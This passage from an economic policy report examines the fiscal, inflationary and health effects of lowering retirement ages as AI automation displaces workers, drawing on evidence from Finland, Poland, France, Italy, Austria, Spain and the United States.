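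Finland provides an estimate that includes taxes as well as benefits. Besides the seven extra months of work that followed the later entry age for the unemployment tunnel, Kyyrä and Pesola measured what people born just before and just after the start of 1950 paid to the state and received from it. VATT gives these differences between the two groups:

| Per worker, 2004–2013 | Effect of the later entry age |
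|---|---|
| Wages | €22,000 more |
| Unemployment benefits | €11,000 less |
| Taxes and contributions minus all benefits | €15,000 more |

The older group paid in €26,000 more per person than it received, and the younger group €41,000 more. Across the 33,000 private-sector workers born in 1950, that €15,000 difference produced a total gain of about €500 million. A government that reopened such a route would presumably lose a similar amount for every birth year the route covered.

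The €15,000 works out to about €26,000 for each additional year of work. This estimate may overstate the gain to the state, because the study does not cover younger workers and so leaves out the refill rate.

Poland's government expected its 2017 cut in the retirement age to cost about 10 billion zlotys in 2018, or roughly 0.5% of GDP, according to IZA World of Labor's *Poland bucks European trend by lowering its retirement age* (2017). The state pension agency thought 331,000 people might retire early, which implies about 30,000 zlotys each. The Italian and German governments both misjudged how many people would retire early, so the Polish forecast may have been much too high or much too low.

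Poland could afford the first years fairly easily. Unemployment was at its lowest since the end of communism, and Gulf Times reported that the state budget had a surplus for the first eight months of 2017. But lowering the retirement age also cancelled a planned rise to 67, by 2020 for men and 2040 for women, so the gap between the actual retirement age and the age set by the old law kept growing.

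A Polish pension falls by around 6% for each year of earlier retirement, so the state can recover a year of extra pension in about 17 years. This reduction is Poland's main protection against the cost of early retirement, but it is weakest for low earners and does not work for people on the minimum pension. A woman who retires at 60 instead of 67 gets about a third less, and if that takes her below the minimum, the state makes up the difference. The OECD warned that more people, especially women, would come to rely on minimum pensions, which their past contributions do not fully cover.

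### France's suspended pension reform

In 2023 France began raising its minimum pension age by three months for each birth year, up to 64. Parliament suspended the increase in December 2025. The age stays at 62 years and nine months until January 2028, then starts to rise again (Dauvin, 2026, *Réforme et suspension de la réforme des retraites*). Most people born between 1964 and 1968 can retire three months earlier than under the 2023 schedule, and those born in the first three months of 1965 can retire six months earlier. Dauvin estimates that the suspension will make the labour force about 88,000 smaller in 2030 but will make almost no difference in the long run.

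Estimates of the cost have risen. An early one, given in committee at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was €100 million for 2026 and €1.4 billion for 2027. That was before the government extended the suspension to people who had been left out. COR's *Les écarts de dépenses, de ressources et de solde* (2026) puts the cost at about €1.8 billion a year from 2026 to 2032, and nothing after that. The *Avis 2026* (2026) of the Comité de suivi des retraites, an expert committee that monitors the system, puts it at nearly €2 billion in 2030, with €13 billion in added debt between 2026 and 2033.

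These sums are small beside total pension spending, which COR (2026) puts at €422 billion in 2025, or 14.1% of GDP. But the system already runs a deficit, and €2 billion is more than a quarter of the €6.8 billion shortfall that COR projects for 2030. The law that suspended the reform also restricted the right to draw a pension while working, which should save nearly €2 billion in 2030, so other pensioners are in effect paying for the suspension. The suspension remains controversial, and *Gel de la réforme des retraites* (Carbonnet, 2026) reports that the Senate's general rapporteur for the budget called it a very expensive gift during the debate on the 2027 budget.

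The official figures cover only pension spending, so they leave out the wider loss of tax. To estimate the full effect, COR asked three teams of economists to simulate a one-year increase in the retirement age. They found that it would eventually add 200,000 to 240,000 jobs and improve the public finances by about 0.3% to 0.7% of GDP, or €9 billion to €21 billion a year at the 2025 level of GDP. A quarter of that, for a three-month change, is roughly €2 billion to €5 billion a year, which suggests the true cost of the suspension is above €1.8 billion.

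If lowering the retirement age by a year had the exact opposite effect of raising it, the change would cost France €9 billion to €21 billion annually. This is only a rough guide, because the simulations are of a permanent increase in the age, and firms may respond differently when workers leave than when they stay. The gain from raising the age is also much smaller at first, between 0.05% and 0.4% of GDP after two years, partly because unemployment rises while the labour market absorbs the additional workers.

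### Why automation weakens pensions paid from wages

The American retirement fund gets about 91% of its income from payroll taxes, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The fund took in $1,249 billion in 2025 and spent $1,449 billion, covering the difference from its reserves. The trustees expect the reserves to run out in the last quarter of 2032, when the fund's income would cover 78% of promised benefits. If Congress merged the retirement fund with the better-funded disability fund, the combined reserves would last until the third quarter of 2034, and income would then cover 83%.

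The long-term outlook has also worsened. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* estimates that Social Security's two trust funds together will fall short by an average of 4.42% of taxable pay over 75 years. That is up from 3.82% a year earlier, mostly because the trustees now expect fewer births. A lower retirement age would add to this shortfall, which Congress has not yet found the money to close.

Automation can reduce the income of a pension fund financed by payroll contributions, even while the economy grows. A displaced worker stops paying contributions, and the employer owes none for the machine that does the work. If automation shifts pay towards a few very well-paid people, the US Social Security fund loses more income, because the payroll tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's yearly earnings.

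A pay-as-you-go pension system needs a contribution rate equal to its spending divided by total wages. The table shows this rate for a country that spends 14% of GDP on pensions, and for the same country if earlier retirement raises spending to 16%.

| Pension spending | Rate on wages, labour share 60% | Rate on wages, labour share 50% | Rate on all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% of GDP | 23.3% | 28.0% | 14.0% |
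| 16% of GDP | 26.7% | 32.0% | 16.0% |

Earlier retirement and a falling labour share together raise the tax rate on wages from 23.3% to 32%. A tax on all income would need to rise by only two percentage points, regardless of how much of that income went to workers.

In COR's simulations, an extra €6 billion in employer contributions eliminates up to 50,000 French jobs within two years. Higher contributions also make workers more expensive relative to machines, which gives employers more reason to automate and shrinks the wage base further. France has little room to raise contributions. The Comité de suivi des retraites cannot recommend an increase because the rate has already reached the 28% ceiling set by decree.

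A pension system can also stay closer to balance by paying smaller pensions. Polish pension accounts grow in line with total wages and GDP, so if automation holds wages down, future pensions shrink as well, and retirees bear the loss.

### Taxing capital or automation instead

Lantz's proposal to tax the profits of technology firms is appealing because it would move money from the owners of the machines to the people the machines replaced. However, the $700 billion he cites is what four of those firms plan to spend on AI, not their profit. Most tax systems let firms deduct the cost of investment, so a tax on profits may raise the least while the firms are building the most data centres.

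A new tax that raised $200 billion a year would only have closed the gap between the American retirement fund's income and spending in 2025, leaving nothing to pay for earlier retirement.

A tax on automation, often called a robot tax, can save a job or raise money for a pension, but it cannot do both with the same machine. Suppose a worker makes a part for $3 and a machine can make it for $2.80. A tax of 30 cents on each machine-made part raises the machine's cost to $3.10, so the firm keeps the worker and the state collects nothing. If the machine can make the part for $1.50, the firm buys it despite the tax, and the state collects 30 cents a part but the worker loses the job.

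The robot tax has one advantage in that it mostly stops "so-so" automation, which replaces people while adding little to output. In the first example, the economy therefore loses only 20 cents a part. The tax is much harder to apply to software than to robots. A tax office can count welding robots, but it would struggle to decide how much of an accounting program replaces clerks and how much helps them.

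Profits are easier to define, but firms can move them abroad. Heavy taxes on profits may also reduce investment, and more capital per worker is one of the main reasons to expect automation to raise wages. A tax only on profits above the return investors need would do less damage, because the investment would still be worthwhile. Such a tax might suit AI well if a few firms come to dominate it, but nobody yet knows how large or lasting their profits will be.

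A broad income tax could raise the money without singling out machines. France already has one, the CSG, which applies to pensions and investment income as well as wages. The Sénat finance committee estimates that raising it by one percentage point would bring in €17.5 billion, compared with €6.2 billion to €7.3 billion from one more point of pension contributions. On that estimate, an increase of about 0.1 points in the CSG would pay for the suspension. Cutting the retirement age by one year, which would cost €9 billion to €21 billion, would require an increase of 0.5 to 1.2 points. Most of the money would still come from workers and pensioners, but CSG revenue would hold up better than contributions if income shifted towards capital.

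### Whether growth from AI could pay for it

The most hopeful argument is that AI will make countries rich enough to afford earlier retirement. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030. If a country spends 14% of GDP on pensions and raises them only in line with prices, that growth would cut the share to 10.6%. The difference, 3.4% of GDP, is almost five times the upper French estimate of how much a one-year change in the retirement age affects the budget. On those figures, the country could lower the age by several years without spending a larger share of GDP on pensions than it does now.

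The state can use the gains from automation to pay for a lower retirement age only if it can tax them. If it relies on contributions from wages, total wages have to grow, not just GDP. Suppose the labour share of income falls from 60% to about 45% while GDP rises by 32%. Total wages would stay the same, so the pension fund would collect no more than before, and all the extra income would go to owners of capital. The country could afford earlier retirement in principle, but its pension system would need a new source of tax to pay for it.

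In the United States, taxable pay would have to be about a fifth higher, with benefits unchanged, just to cover current promises. The combined Social Security funds cost 15.37% of taxable pay in 2026 and take in 12.91%. The trustees raised their forecast for real earnings growth by 0.28 percentage points a year up to 2035, which improved the outlook, but lower births, lower immigration and tax cuts outweighed it. The French committee regards AI as a major source of uncertainty for growth and employment, but thinks it would be hard to include in the projections at this stage.

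A government that lowers the retirement age now starts paying for it immediately, while the tax revenue from AI may come years later or not at all. The French dispute over a delay of three months suggests that raising the age again would be hard if the revenue never came. A government could reduce this risk by tying each cut in the age to tax revenue it has already collected.

If machines became so productive that human work hardly mattered, early retirement would cost less in lost tax. In the formula, *T* and *t* would both approach zero, and an employed retiree would cost about €13,000 a year instead of €23,300. But the state would also have almost no wages to tax, so it would need other revenue. This would be hardest for countries that import their AI. If a Philippine call centre replaces its staff with software from an American company, much of the profit will go to the United States,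 while the Philippine government still has to pay the pensions.

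## Whether earlier retirement raises prices

A person who retires stops producing goods and services but keeps buying them. If many people retire at once and nobody takes over their work, firms have less to sell but almost as many buyers, so they can charge more. Employers who still need staff may also have to raise pay to attract them, and will probably pass some of that cost on to customers.

Central banks use the output gap to judge this kind of pressure. The gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could keep producing with stable prices and full employment. In *Navigating economic shocks*, a speech he gave as vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank, or Fed), Jefferson (2026) explains that a positive gap means excess demand and pushes inflation up. Early retirement reduces what the economy can produce, so its effect on prices depends on how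 much demand also falls.

### Who retires and who replaces them

Suppose a worker costs her employer €40,000 a year, of which the state takes €16,000 and she keeps €24,000. For simplicity, suppose also that she produces as much as she costs, that everyone spends their whole income, and that the state borrows any extra money it needs.

If she retires on a pension of €20,000 and nobody replaces her, output falls by €40,000 but her spending falls by only €4,000. If a displaced worker moves from a €15,000 unemployment benefit to the same pension, spending rises by €5,000 and output stays the same, because the worker was already producing nothing. The middle row of the table shows a retiree replaced by an unemployed person who produces €30,000 and keeps €18,000 of it.

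| Who retires | Change in output | Change in spending | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed worker, job left empty | −€40,000 | −€4,000 | €36,000 |
| Employed worker, job refilled | −€10,000 | −€1,000 | €9,000 |
| Displaced worker | 0 | +€5,000 | €5,000 |

The excess demand in each row equals the amount the state borrows. So the yearly budget costs in the last section also roughly measure the pressure on prices, as long as the state borrows to cover them.

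If 20 people in an economy of 1,000 such workers retired and their jobs stayed empty, there would be €39.9 million of spending and €39.2 million of goods. Prices would have to rise by about 1.8% for the two to match. If 20 displaced people retired instead, the rise would be only about 0.25%.

These figures assume that firms cannot produce more. If many people are looking for work and factories have idle machines, firms can meet the extra demand by hiring, and the effect on prices should be small. Supporters of a lower retirement age usually have this kind of high unemployment in mind. The effect should be largest when workers are already scarce, which is also when young people least need older workers to retire.

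Taxes can close the gap between demand and output if the state raises €36,000 from other people and they cut their spending by the same amount. Those people still lose, but through higher taxes instead of higher prices. A tax on people who would have saved half of the money closes only half of the gap, and a higher sales tax itself raises prices. Cutting other benefits closes nearly all of the gap, because people on low incomes spend almost everything they receive. If the retiree's job stays empty, paying her less helps little, because most of the gap comes from the lost output. A pension of €16,000 would still leave excess demand of €32,000.

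### A single rise in prices or lasting inflation

Suppose inflation is normally 2% and the 20 workers all retire in the same year. Prices rise by about 3.8% that year and by 2% a year afterwards. They stay 1.8% higher than they would have been, but inflation has returned to normal.

In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Fed governor Cook (2026) reasons in the same way that American tariffs should raise the price level only once, but warns that even a temporary shock can last if firms build it into their prices and workers build it into their wage demands. After a cut in the retirement age, employees might win an extra 1.8% in wages to make up for higher prices, and firms might then raise prices again. If the state also raises pensions in line with prices and keeps borrowing to pay them, the excess demand returns every year.

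Whether this continues depends on the central bank. Jefferson suggests that a central bank may be right to ignore a shock that will reverse before higher interest rates can take effect. A lower retirement age does not reverse, so the central bank would probably have to raise rates if demand stayed too high. Young people could then lose some of the jobs that the retirements had opened.

### The wave of American retirements after 2020

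The size of these effects is uncertain because neither the research on pandemic retirements nor the research on ageing measures how prices change when a government lowers the retirement age. The pandemic does show what happened when many older people left work within a short time.

*The Great Retirement Boom* (Montes, Smith and Dajon, 2022) estimates that in October 2022 about 1.6 million more Americans were retired than would be expected from ageing, earlier trends and the state of the economy. The number of retirees had been slightly below the expected level before the pandemic, so the increase relative to that level was 2.1 million, enough to explain a little over half of the fall in labour force participation. MNI's *Excess Retirements Peak, Set to Recede* reports that Miguel Faria-e-Castro of the St. Louis Fed put the excess higher, at 2.95 million at its peak, or about 80% of all missing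 workers. He called this a rough calculation that ignored immigration and deaths.

In November 2022, with inflation near a four-decade high, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said the Fed could not count on more workers to ease pressure on wages and prices (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). In *Is a Labor Challenge Coming?*, Barkin (2022) also expected a shortage of workers to push up inflation until firms became more productive or more people joined the workforce.

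Retirements seem to have caused only a small part of the inflation of 2022. An IMF summary republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, estimates that labour shortages of every kind added at least 1.5 percentage points to wage growth in both the United States and Britain. Kuwait Times' *Retirements common factor in US, UK labor shortage* reports that missing older workers accounted for 35% of the British shortage. If wages responded in proportion, their absence added about half a point to British wage growth. If wages make up 60% of firms' costs, prices would then rise by about 0.3%. The true figure could be higher, since 1.5 points is a minimum, but it would have to be many times higher to explain much of that inflation.

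It could also be lower, because many of the American retirees would probably not have taken the jobs that employers were struggling to fill. Most of those jobs were low-paid, whereas excess retirements in the United States were most common among people with degrees.

The pandemic is an imperfect guide to a pension reform. *Pandemic Labor Force Participation and Net Worth Fluctuations* (2023) attributes more than 80% of the excess retirements in 2020 and 2021 to gains on shares, houses and other assets. People who become richer also spend more, so the same gains raised demand while reducing the workforce. A tax-financed state pension would not raise demand in this way. About two thirds of the excess retirees were also already 65 or older when the pandemic began, whereas a cut in the retirement age to 60 would mostly affect younger people.

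According to The FRED Blog's *The rise and fall of excess retirements*, labour force participation among Americans over 55 had not recovered by June 2025. By then, inflation had fallen far below its peak. This fits the idea that a smaller workforce raises prices once rather than every year, though many other things changed in those years, including interest rates.

### Poland after 2017

Poland lowered its retirement age in 2017 during a boom, when the effect on prices should have been unusually large. The expected early retirees made up 2% of all workers, and wages were already growing at their fastest pace in five years, Gulf Times reported. The central bank expected 80,000 people to leave the workforce that year because of the change, according to BloombergQuint's *Unemployment So Low It's Time for Poland to Worry About It* (2017).

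Workers from Ukraine eased the shortage. Polish employers requested more than 900,000 short-term permits for them in the first half of 2017, compared with 1.26 million in all of 2016. Not every request brought a worker, but the rise was large relative to the expected number of retirees. In September 2017 the central bank's governor, Adam Glapiński, said the inflow was reducing pressure on the labour market.

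Higher pay need not raise prices if workers also produce more. Economists therefore look at unit labour costs, the labour cost of each unit of output. If pay rises by 6% and output per worker by 4%, unit labour costs rise by about 1.9%. *Labour markets*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that these costs are more likely to rise when demand for workers is strong and supply is limited, as was the case in Poland.

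Polish unit labour costs did start to grow faster. NBP's *Inflation Report* (2017), published by the central bank in November, attributed this to rising demand across the economy. NBP's *Inflation Report* (2018), published the following March, still called the growth moderate because productivity was also improving. In October 2017, the bank's rate-setters had seen no threat to their inflation target, according to ING's *Poland MPC on hold still sound dovish* (2017). ING itself expected inflation to slow to 1.5% by December.

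Some of the new pensioners also kept working. Jaworski's *Why has Poland's retirement age been lowered?* reports that the number of working retirees rose by more than 90,000 in 2017. Polish law let people officially retire and soon return to the same job, sometimes for lower pay. In the example above, a worker who did this on unchanged pay would produce as much as before and have €20,000 more to spend, so excess demand would be €20,000 instead of €36,000. She would also leave no vacancy for another worker.

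The long-run loss of output also looks gradual. Jaworski cites a forecast by WiseEuropa and the Association of Polish Economists that the lower age would reduce average growth between 2017 and 2050 from 2.27% to 2.13% a year. If spending growth stayed the same, annual inflation would be only about 0.14 percentage points higher, which the central bank could easily offset. Output would still be more than 4% smaller by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. There is therefore no sign of a surge in prices in Poland, but immigration and fast productivity growth may have hidden a modest effect.

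### Whether ageing societies have more inflation

An ageing population, like a lower retirement age, leaves fewer workers to supply each consumer. GIS Reports' *Rethinking the link between demography and inflation* summarises a 2020 book in which Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan argue that ageing in the West and China will revive inflation over the coming decades.

In *The enduring link between demography and inflation*, Juselius and Takáts (2018) found some support for this in data on 22 rich countries from 1870 to 2016. They related inflation to the population shares of 17 age groups, adjusting for interest rates, the output gap and shocks that hit all countries in the same year. Inflation tended to be higher when there were more children and older people relative to people of working age. They estimated that changes in the age structure raised American inflation by about 7 percentage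 points between the 1950s and the mid-1970s, then lowered it by about as much.

Japan seems to be a counterexample, because its population aged rapidly after the early 1990s while inflation stayed low. One possible reason is that China's workforce was still growing, so Japan could import goods that its own workers no longer made. Countries can't all rely on imports in this way if they age at the same time. The financial crisis of the early 1990s also weakened demand in Japan.

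The contrary evidence extends beyond Japan. Juselius and Takáts cite Yoon and colleagues, who used data on 30 economies from 1960 to 2013 and found lower inflation in countries with more people over 65. Juselius and Takáts also estimate that people over 80 lower inflation, and they attribute such results mainly to this group. They suggest that the group's size reflects longer lives, and that people who expect to live longer save more.

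A worker who will retire at 60 instead of 65 has five fewer years to save and five more years of retirement to fund. If the pension is small, younger workers may cut their spending now, which would hold prices down. If the state promises a full pension, they have less reason to save.

The age studies also cannot separate 61-year-olds who work from those who have retired, since both belong to the same age group. Their results may also partly reflect central banks' mistakes. Juselius and Takáts conclude in *Inflation and demography through time* that the pattern is consistent with central banks reacting late to demographic change. Central banks should find it easier to allow for a pension reform that a government announces years ahead.

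### AI raises demand before it lowers costs

AI could make up for the missing workers by speeding up growth in output per hour. If 20 out of 1,000 workers retire, the other 980 have to produce about 2% more each to keep output the same. American output per hour grew by about 2.2% in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), so the loss would equal roughly one year of growth at that rate.

In 2026, however, central bankers mostly worried about AI raising prices. Cook said in May that companies had announced plans for more than $1.5 trillion of data centres and had built only a small part of them. Prices of chips and software had risen significantly, electricity and water each cost about 5% more than a year earlier, and wages in specialist construction trades had picked up. Information Age's *How the AI boom is worsening Australia's inflation problem* (2026) reports that Australia's central bank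 also cited technology prices when it raised interest rates.

By November, Jefferson was saying the AI buildout was already raising demand and inflation, and that higher productivity would bring relief only "in the future". Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, also reports that the Fed was likely to raise interest rates at its 8–9 December meeting.

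Data centres have a smaller overall effect on the economy than their cost suggests. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that weaker housing investment has offset much of the boom in data centres, leaving total private investment roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. It describes AI as heating up the economy moderately, with no clear sign yet of falling prices.

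A government that lowered the retirement age now and borrowed to pay for it would add to demand before AI had done much to increase supply. The risk of higher prices would be greatest if the policy encouraged electricians and builders to retire, because data centres need them and AI cannot yet replace them.

Later on, the danger may be too little demand. Nordqvist (2026), in *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect inflation*, reports that the bank's governor, Fabio Panetta, expects the eventual effect on prices to depend partly on who receives the gains. Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, explains that if most of the gains go to owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income, demand and prices will rise less. Workers who fear for their jobs may also save more. If demand is weak for these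 reasons, a government could tax the owners to pay for early pensions, and firms could meet the retirees' extra spending without raising prices much.

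## What early retirement does to workers' income and health

Earlier retirement costs taxpayers money and may raise prices, so it should at least make retirees better off. Whether they are better off depends on what they would otherwise have lived on.

The worker in the budget example can draw a pension of €20,000 a year from 60 or €25,000 a year from 65. If she loses her job to automation at 60, she can claim the pension immediately, live on unemployment benefit of €15,000 a year, or take a new job that pays €18,000 a year after tax. The table shows her total income from 60 until she dies, ignoring interest and inflation.

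| Choice at 60 | First year | Total by 70 | Total by 85 | Total by 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension immediately | €20,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 | €700,000 |
| Benefit for two years, then a pension of €22,000 | €15,000 | €206,000 | €536,000 | €756,000 |
| Benefit for five years, then the full pension | €15,000 | €200,000 | €575,000 | €825,000 |
| New job for five years, then the full pension | €18,000 | €215,000 | €590,000 | €840,000 |

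The immediate pension pays the most in the first year but the least in total by the time she is 85. It would leave her with more than the new job only if she died before 67. But many displaced people of her age never find another job, and few countries pay unemployment benefit for five years. Without either, she would have no income until 65, so even a heavily reduced pension would be better.

Italy's Quota 100 scheme was fairly generous by this measure. People retired 2.3 years early on average, and the PBO reports that each year reduced their pension by 3.8% to 5.2%. This implies a lifelong cut of about 9% for private-sector employees, 10% for the self-employed and 12% for public employees. Counting pension payments alone, a private-sector employee who retired at 63 would have to live to about 89 before the cut outweighed the extra years of pension. For a public employee, the age is about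 82. Those who left a job also gave up an average of 2.3 years of pay, which was usually a much larger loss than the pension cut.

American reductions are steeper. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2016) note in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* that someone with a full retirement age of 66 who claims at 62 permanently gets only 75% of the full pension. Nearly a third of Americans claim as soon as they turn 62, and on average they are less educated, less healthy and lower paid than people who wait. The cut therefore falls mostly on people who can least afford it. In Europe, Weber (2024) found that early retirees were more likely than people still at work to regret not having saved more.

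### Low pensions among Polish women

Since 2017, Polish women have again been able to retire at 60, five years before men, and most do so almost as soon as they reach that age. According to the OECD, women first drew a pension at an average age of 60.6 in 2024, and men at 65.1. Among people aged 60 to 64, 25% of women had a job, compared with 62% of men.

Retiring early lowers Polish women's pensions because they pay in for fewer years and the money has to last longer. XYZ's *Poland’s pension system* reports that women's net replacement rate, meaning their pension as a share of earlier take-home pay, is projected to be about 25 percentage points lower than men's. This is the widest gap in the OECD, and most member countries have no gap.

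The projection compares men and women who earn average wages, so the gap comes mainly from the difference in their retirement ages. The cancelled rise to 67 would have removed that difference by 2040. Women who earn less than the average will have even smaller pensions.

The minimum pension protects the poorest women, but it also weakens their reason to work longer. Suppose a woman's contributions would pay for 800 zlotys a month at 60, and the state tops this up to a minimum of 1,000. If the pension she has earned grows by 6% for each year she waits, it will take nearly four years to reach the minimum, and the extra work won't raise the pension she receives until then.

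### Why retirees look less healthy than workers

Retirees are less healthy than workers of the same age, but this does not show that retirement harms health, because ill people retire earlier. Suppose 20 out of 100 people aged 60 are ill and have a 3% chance of dying within a year, while the other 80 have a 0.5% chance. If 15 of the ill people and 15 of the healthy ones retire, the average risk is 1.75% among the retirees and about 0.7% among the workers. Retirees would die about two and a half times as often as workers even if retirement had no effect on anyone's health.

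Differences in pension rules allow a better comparison. If a rule lets people retire at 60 in one region but not in a similar one, researchers can compare everyone in the two regions, whether or not they retired. Suppose the share of people who retire is 10 percentage points higher in the first region, and the share who die is 0.2 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.2 by 10 gives an extra risk of death of two percentage points for each person who retired because of the rule. This works only if the rule has no effect on health except through retirement.

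*Retirement and health outcomes in a meta-analytical framework* (Filomena and Picchio, 2022) collected 308 results from 85 articles. Retirement improved health in 28% of the results and worsened it in 12%, with no significant effect in the other 60%. The average effect was very small.

The effect of retirement on health depends heavily on how researchers measure health. For general health, which people often rate themselves, 24 of 46 results were positive and five were negative. For mortality, only two of 42 were positive and eight were negative. *The causal effect of retirement on health* (2022), which covers 576 results, also attributes most of the disagreement to the use of mortality instead of other measures. Retired people may really feel better without living longer, or they may rate their health higher because they no longer compare themselves with colleagues.

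### Studies that find more deaths after early retirement

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an Austrian scheme that gave older unemployed people in some regions up to four years of benefits. Many of them never went back to work. Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2010), in *Fatal Attraction?*, estimated that early retirement raised the chance of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, or about 13%, among men in manual jobs. They found no such effect among women.

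Later versions covered all occupations outside the steel industry and found smaller effects. *Early Retirement and Mortality Rates of Blue-Collar Men* (2018), a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that each extra year of retirement raised men's chance of dying before 73 by 1.85 percentage points, or 6.8%. Among men who had taken sick leave, the increase was 3.45 points. In the published version, Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues (2020) estimated that men's risk of premature death rose by 5.5% and that they lost 2.2 months of life. The scheme had no significant effect on women's mortality, even though it led women to retire 8.5 months earlier and men only 5.5 months earlier.

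Lifetime income barely changed, so poverty does not explain the Austrian deaths. Kuhn and colleagues suspect the cause was a change in how the men lived. Fitzpatrick and Moore point out that the 2010 version of Kuhn's paper found more deaths from heart attacks, traffic accidents, and diseases related to smoking and heavy drinking.

In the United States, about 10% of men retire in the month they turn 62, when they can first claim a pension. Using death records from 1979 to 2012, Fitzpatrick and Moore's *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (NBER, 2018) finds that men's mortality rises by about 2% at that age. If the whole increase comes from the men who stopped work, their risk of death rises by about 20%. Lung cancer, another lung disease and traffic accidents account for nearly half of the extra deaths. Neither household income nor health insurance changes abruptly at 62, and mortality did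 not jump at 62 in the years when pensions started at 65.

The increase was largest among unmarried men and men who had not finished high school. It was small and uncertain among women, but few American women stop work at exactly 62, so it is unclear from these data whether retirement is safer for them. It is also unclear how long the extra risk lasts. If it lasted until 66, the men who retired would lose about three months of life.

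### Studies that find the opposite

Spain let people who first paid social contributions before 1967 claim a pension at 60, but made most people who started later wait until 65. *The Effect of Removing Early Retirement on Mortality* (Bellés-Obrero, Jiménez-Martín and Ye, 2025) compares people who started in 1966 with people of the same age who started in 1967. Those who started in 1967 stopped working about four months later on average, and their chance of dying between 60 and 69 was 0.9 percentage points higher, an increase of 11%. The effect was about the same for men and women.

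Bellés-Obrero and colleagues calculate that a full year's delay raises the chance of dying at those ages by 32%. That seems too large to come from work alone. Some people who could not claim at 60 may also have had no job, and going without a pension could have harmed them even though they did not work longer. The figure would then overstate the effect of each year of work, but losing the pension option would still have done the same harm.

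Deaths rose most in industries with many accidents, in mentally stressful jobs and among low-skilled workers. They hardly rose among people who had contributed long enough to qualify for partial retirement, which combines part-time work with part of a pension. Bellés-Obrero and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, whose findings differ widely.

| Who | Policy | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
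| Norwegians | Pension two to five years earlier | None |
| Swedish male army officers | Pension five years earlier | Fewer deaths |
| Dutch male civil servants | Pension about eight years earlier | Fewer deaths |
| Dutch men aged 62 to 65 | Tax cut for working longer | Delaying retirement lowered the risk of dying within five years by 32% |
| French workers | Changed pension rules that delayed retirement | None between 61 and 79 |
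| Israelis | Better reward for working longer | Later retirement raised deaths at 75 to 85, but not at 65 to 74 |

The Dutch tax cut and the Spanish reform both delayed retirement but had opposite effects on mortality, possibly because the Dutch men could still retire early, while the Spanish workers no longer could. The Austrian and Spanish results are harder to reconcile, since manual workers did badly when they retired early in Austria and when they had to retire later in Spain. Bellés-Obrero and colleagues suggest that the Austrian men suffered from long unemployment, which was their route into retirement.

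### Losing a job and choosing to retire

Losing a job is much more dangerous than most of these studies find retirement to be. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites a Danish study of workers whose plants closed. Their mortality was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. An early pension starts after the job is lost, so it can't prevent the initial shock, but it may ease the later effects.

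Moving from unemployment to a pension may improve workers' wellbeing even if it brings in no more money. A German study in the review found that unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they became pensioners at retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study of the same transition found a 23% fall in depression. Chan and colleagues attribute these improvements to society expecting unemployed people, but not pensioners, to work. The worker in the first example might therefore prefer the pension to five years of benefit, even though it would cost her €75,000 by the age of 85.

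People who retire by choice usually adjust well. In one study that Chan and colleagues describe, about 70% of retirees felt much the same as before, 25% felt worse for a time and then recovered, and 5% felt better. The study excluded anyone who died within about eight years of retiring, so its results may look better than they should. But between 20% and 30% of retirees say ill health, job loss or family duties forced them to retire, and their wellbeing declines much as it does among the unemployed. Filomena and Picchio also link mandatory or involuntary retirement to slightly worse health. On this evidence, a mandatory retirement age of 60, as in House Bill 6954, is riskier for workers than an option to retire at that age.

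Several studies in the review find that early retirement weakens memory and other mental abilities, and one finds that men lose more than women. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, but people who leave poorly paid or physically demanding jobs often gain some. People with high-status jobs may find retirement harder. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, cites a study of more than 3,000 Chinese retirees in which former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers. Office workers displaced by AI could therefore find early retirement harder than factory workers do, although neither Hills nor the review has direct evidence on this. Volunteering seems to help, even for as little as an hour a week.

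### People just below the retirement age

A lower retirement age can also hurt people who narrowly miss it. Fiorentino and Mandile studied Italian men who were too young for Quota 100. These men were no more likely than before to be unemployed or disabled, but their mental health deteriorated as soon as the scheme began and stayed worse for at least two years. Only men with the required 38 years of contributions were affected. The main symptoms in the SHARE survey data were guilt, self-blame and irritability. The effect was strongest among manual workers and absent among office workers.

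Fiorentino and Mandile attribute this pattern to a sense of unfairness, since other men with identical records could retire. Disappointment alone might produce the same pattern, because men with too few contributions could not have used the scheme at any age. People who were too young to qualify also lost trust in political institutions. The League, the party behind the reform, lost more votes among people the reform excluded than it gained among those the reform helped.

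The retirement age can affect people's mental health years before they reach it. Bertoni, Brunello and Da Re (2022), in *Pension Reforms, Longer Working Horizons and Depression*, studied people aged 50 to 54 in 16 countries, some of whom had just learned they would have to wait longer for a pension. Each extra year of waiting raised a measure of depression by 9.7% among people whose jobs were at above-average risk of automation, and had no clear effect on the rest. Differences in education or in how strenuous the jobs were did not explain this, and people in the jobs at higher risk were more afraid of losing them. A lower retirement age might therefore relieve some of their anxiety, though it would also give them less reason to retrain.

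### People with shorter lives

Raising the retirement age takes a larger share of the pension from people who die earlier. If the age rises from 65 to 67, someone who dies at 72 loses two of seven years of pension, or 29%, while someone who dies at 92 loses two of 27, or about 7%. In Poland, a man in his sixties has less than 20 years left to live on average and a woman about 24, according to Statistics Poland's *Autumn years*.

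Actuarial reductions are based on average lifespans, so claiming a pension early is a good deal for people who die sooner than average and a poor one for people who live longer. If the worker in the first example dies at 70, she loses nothing by claiming at 60 instead of 65. If she lives to 95, she loses €125,000.

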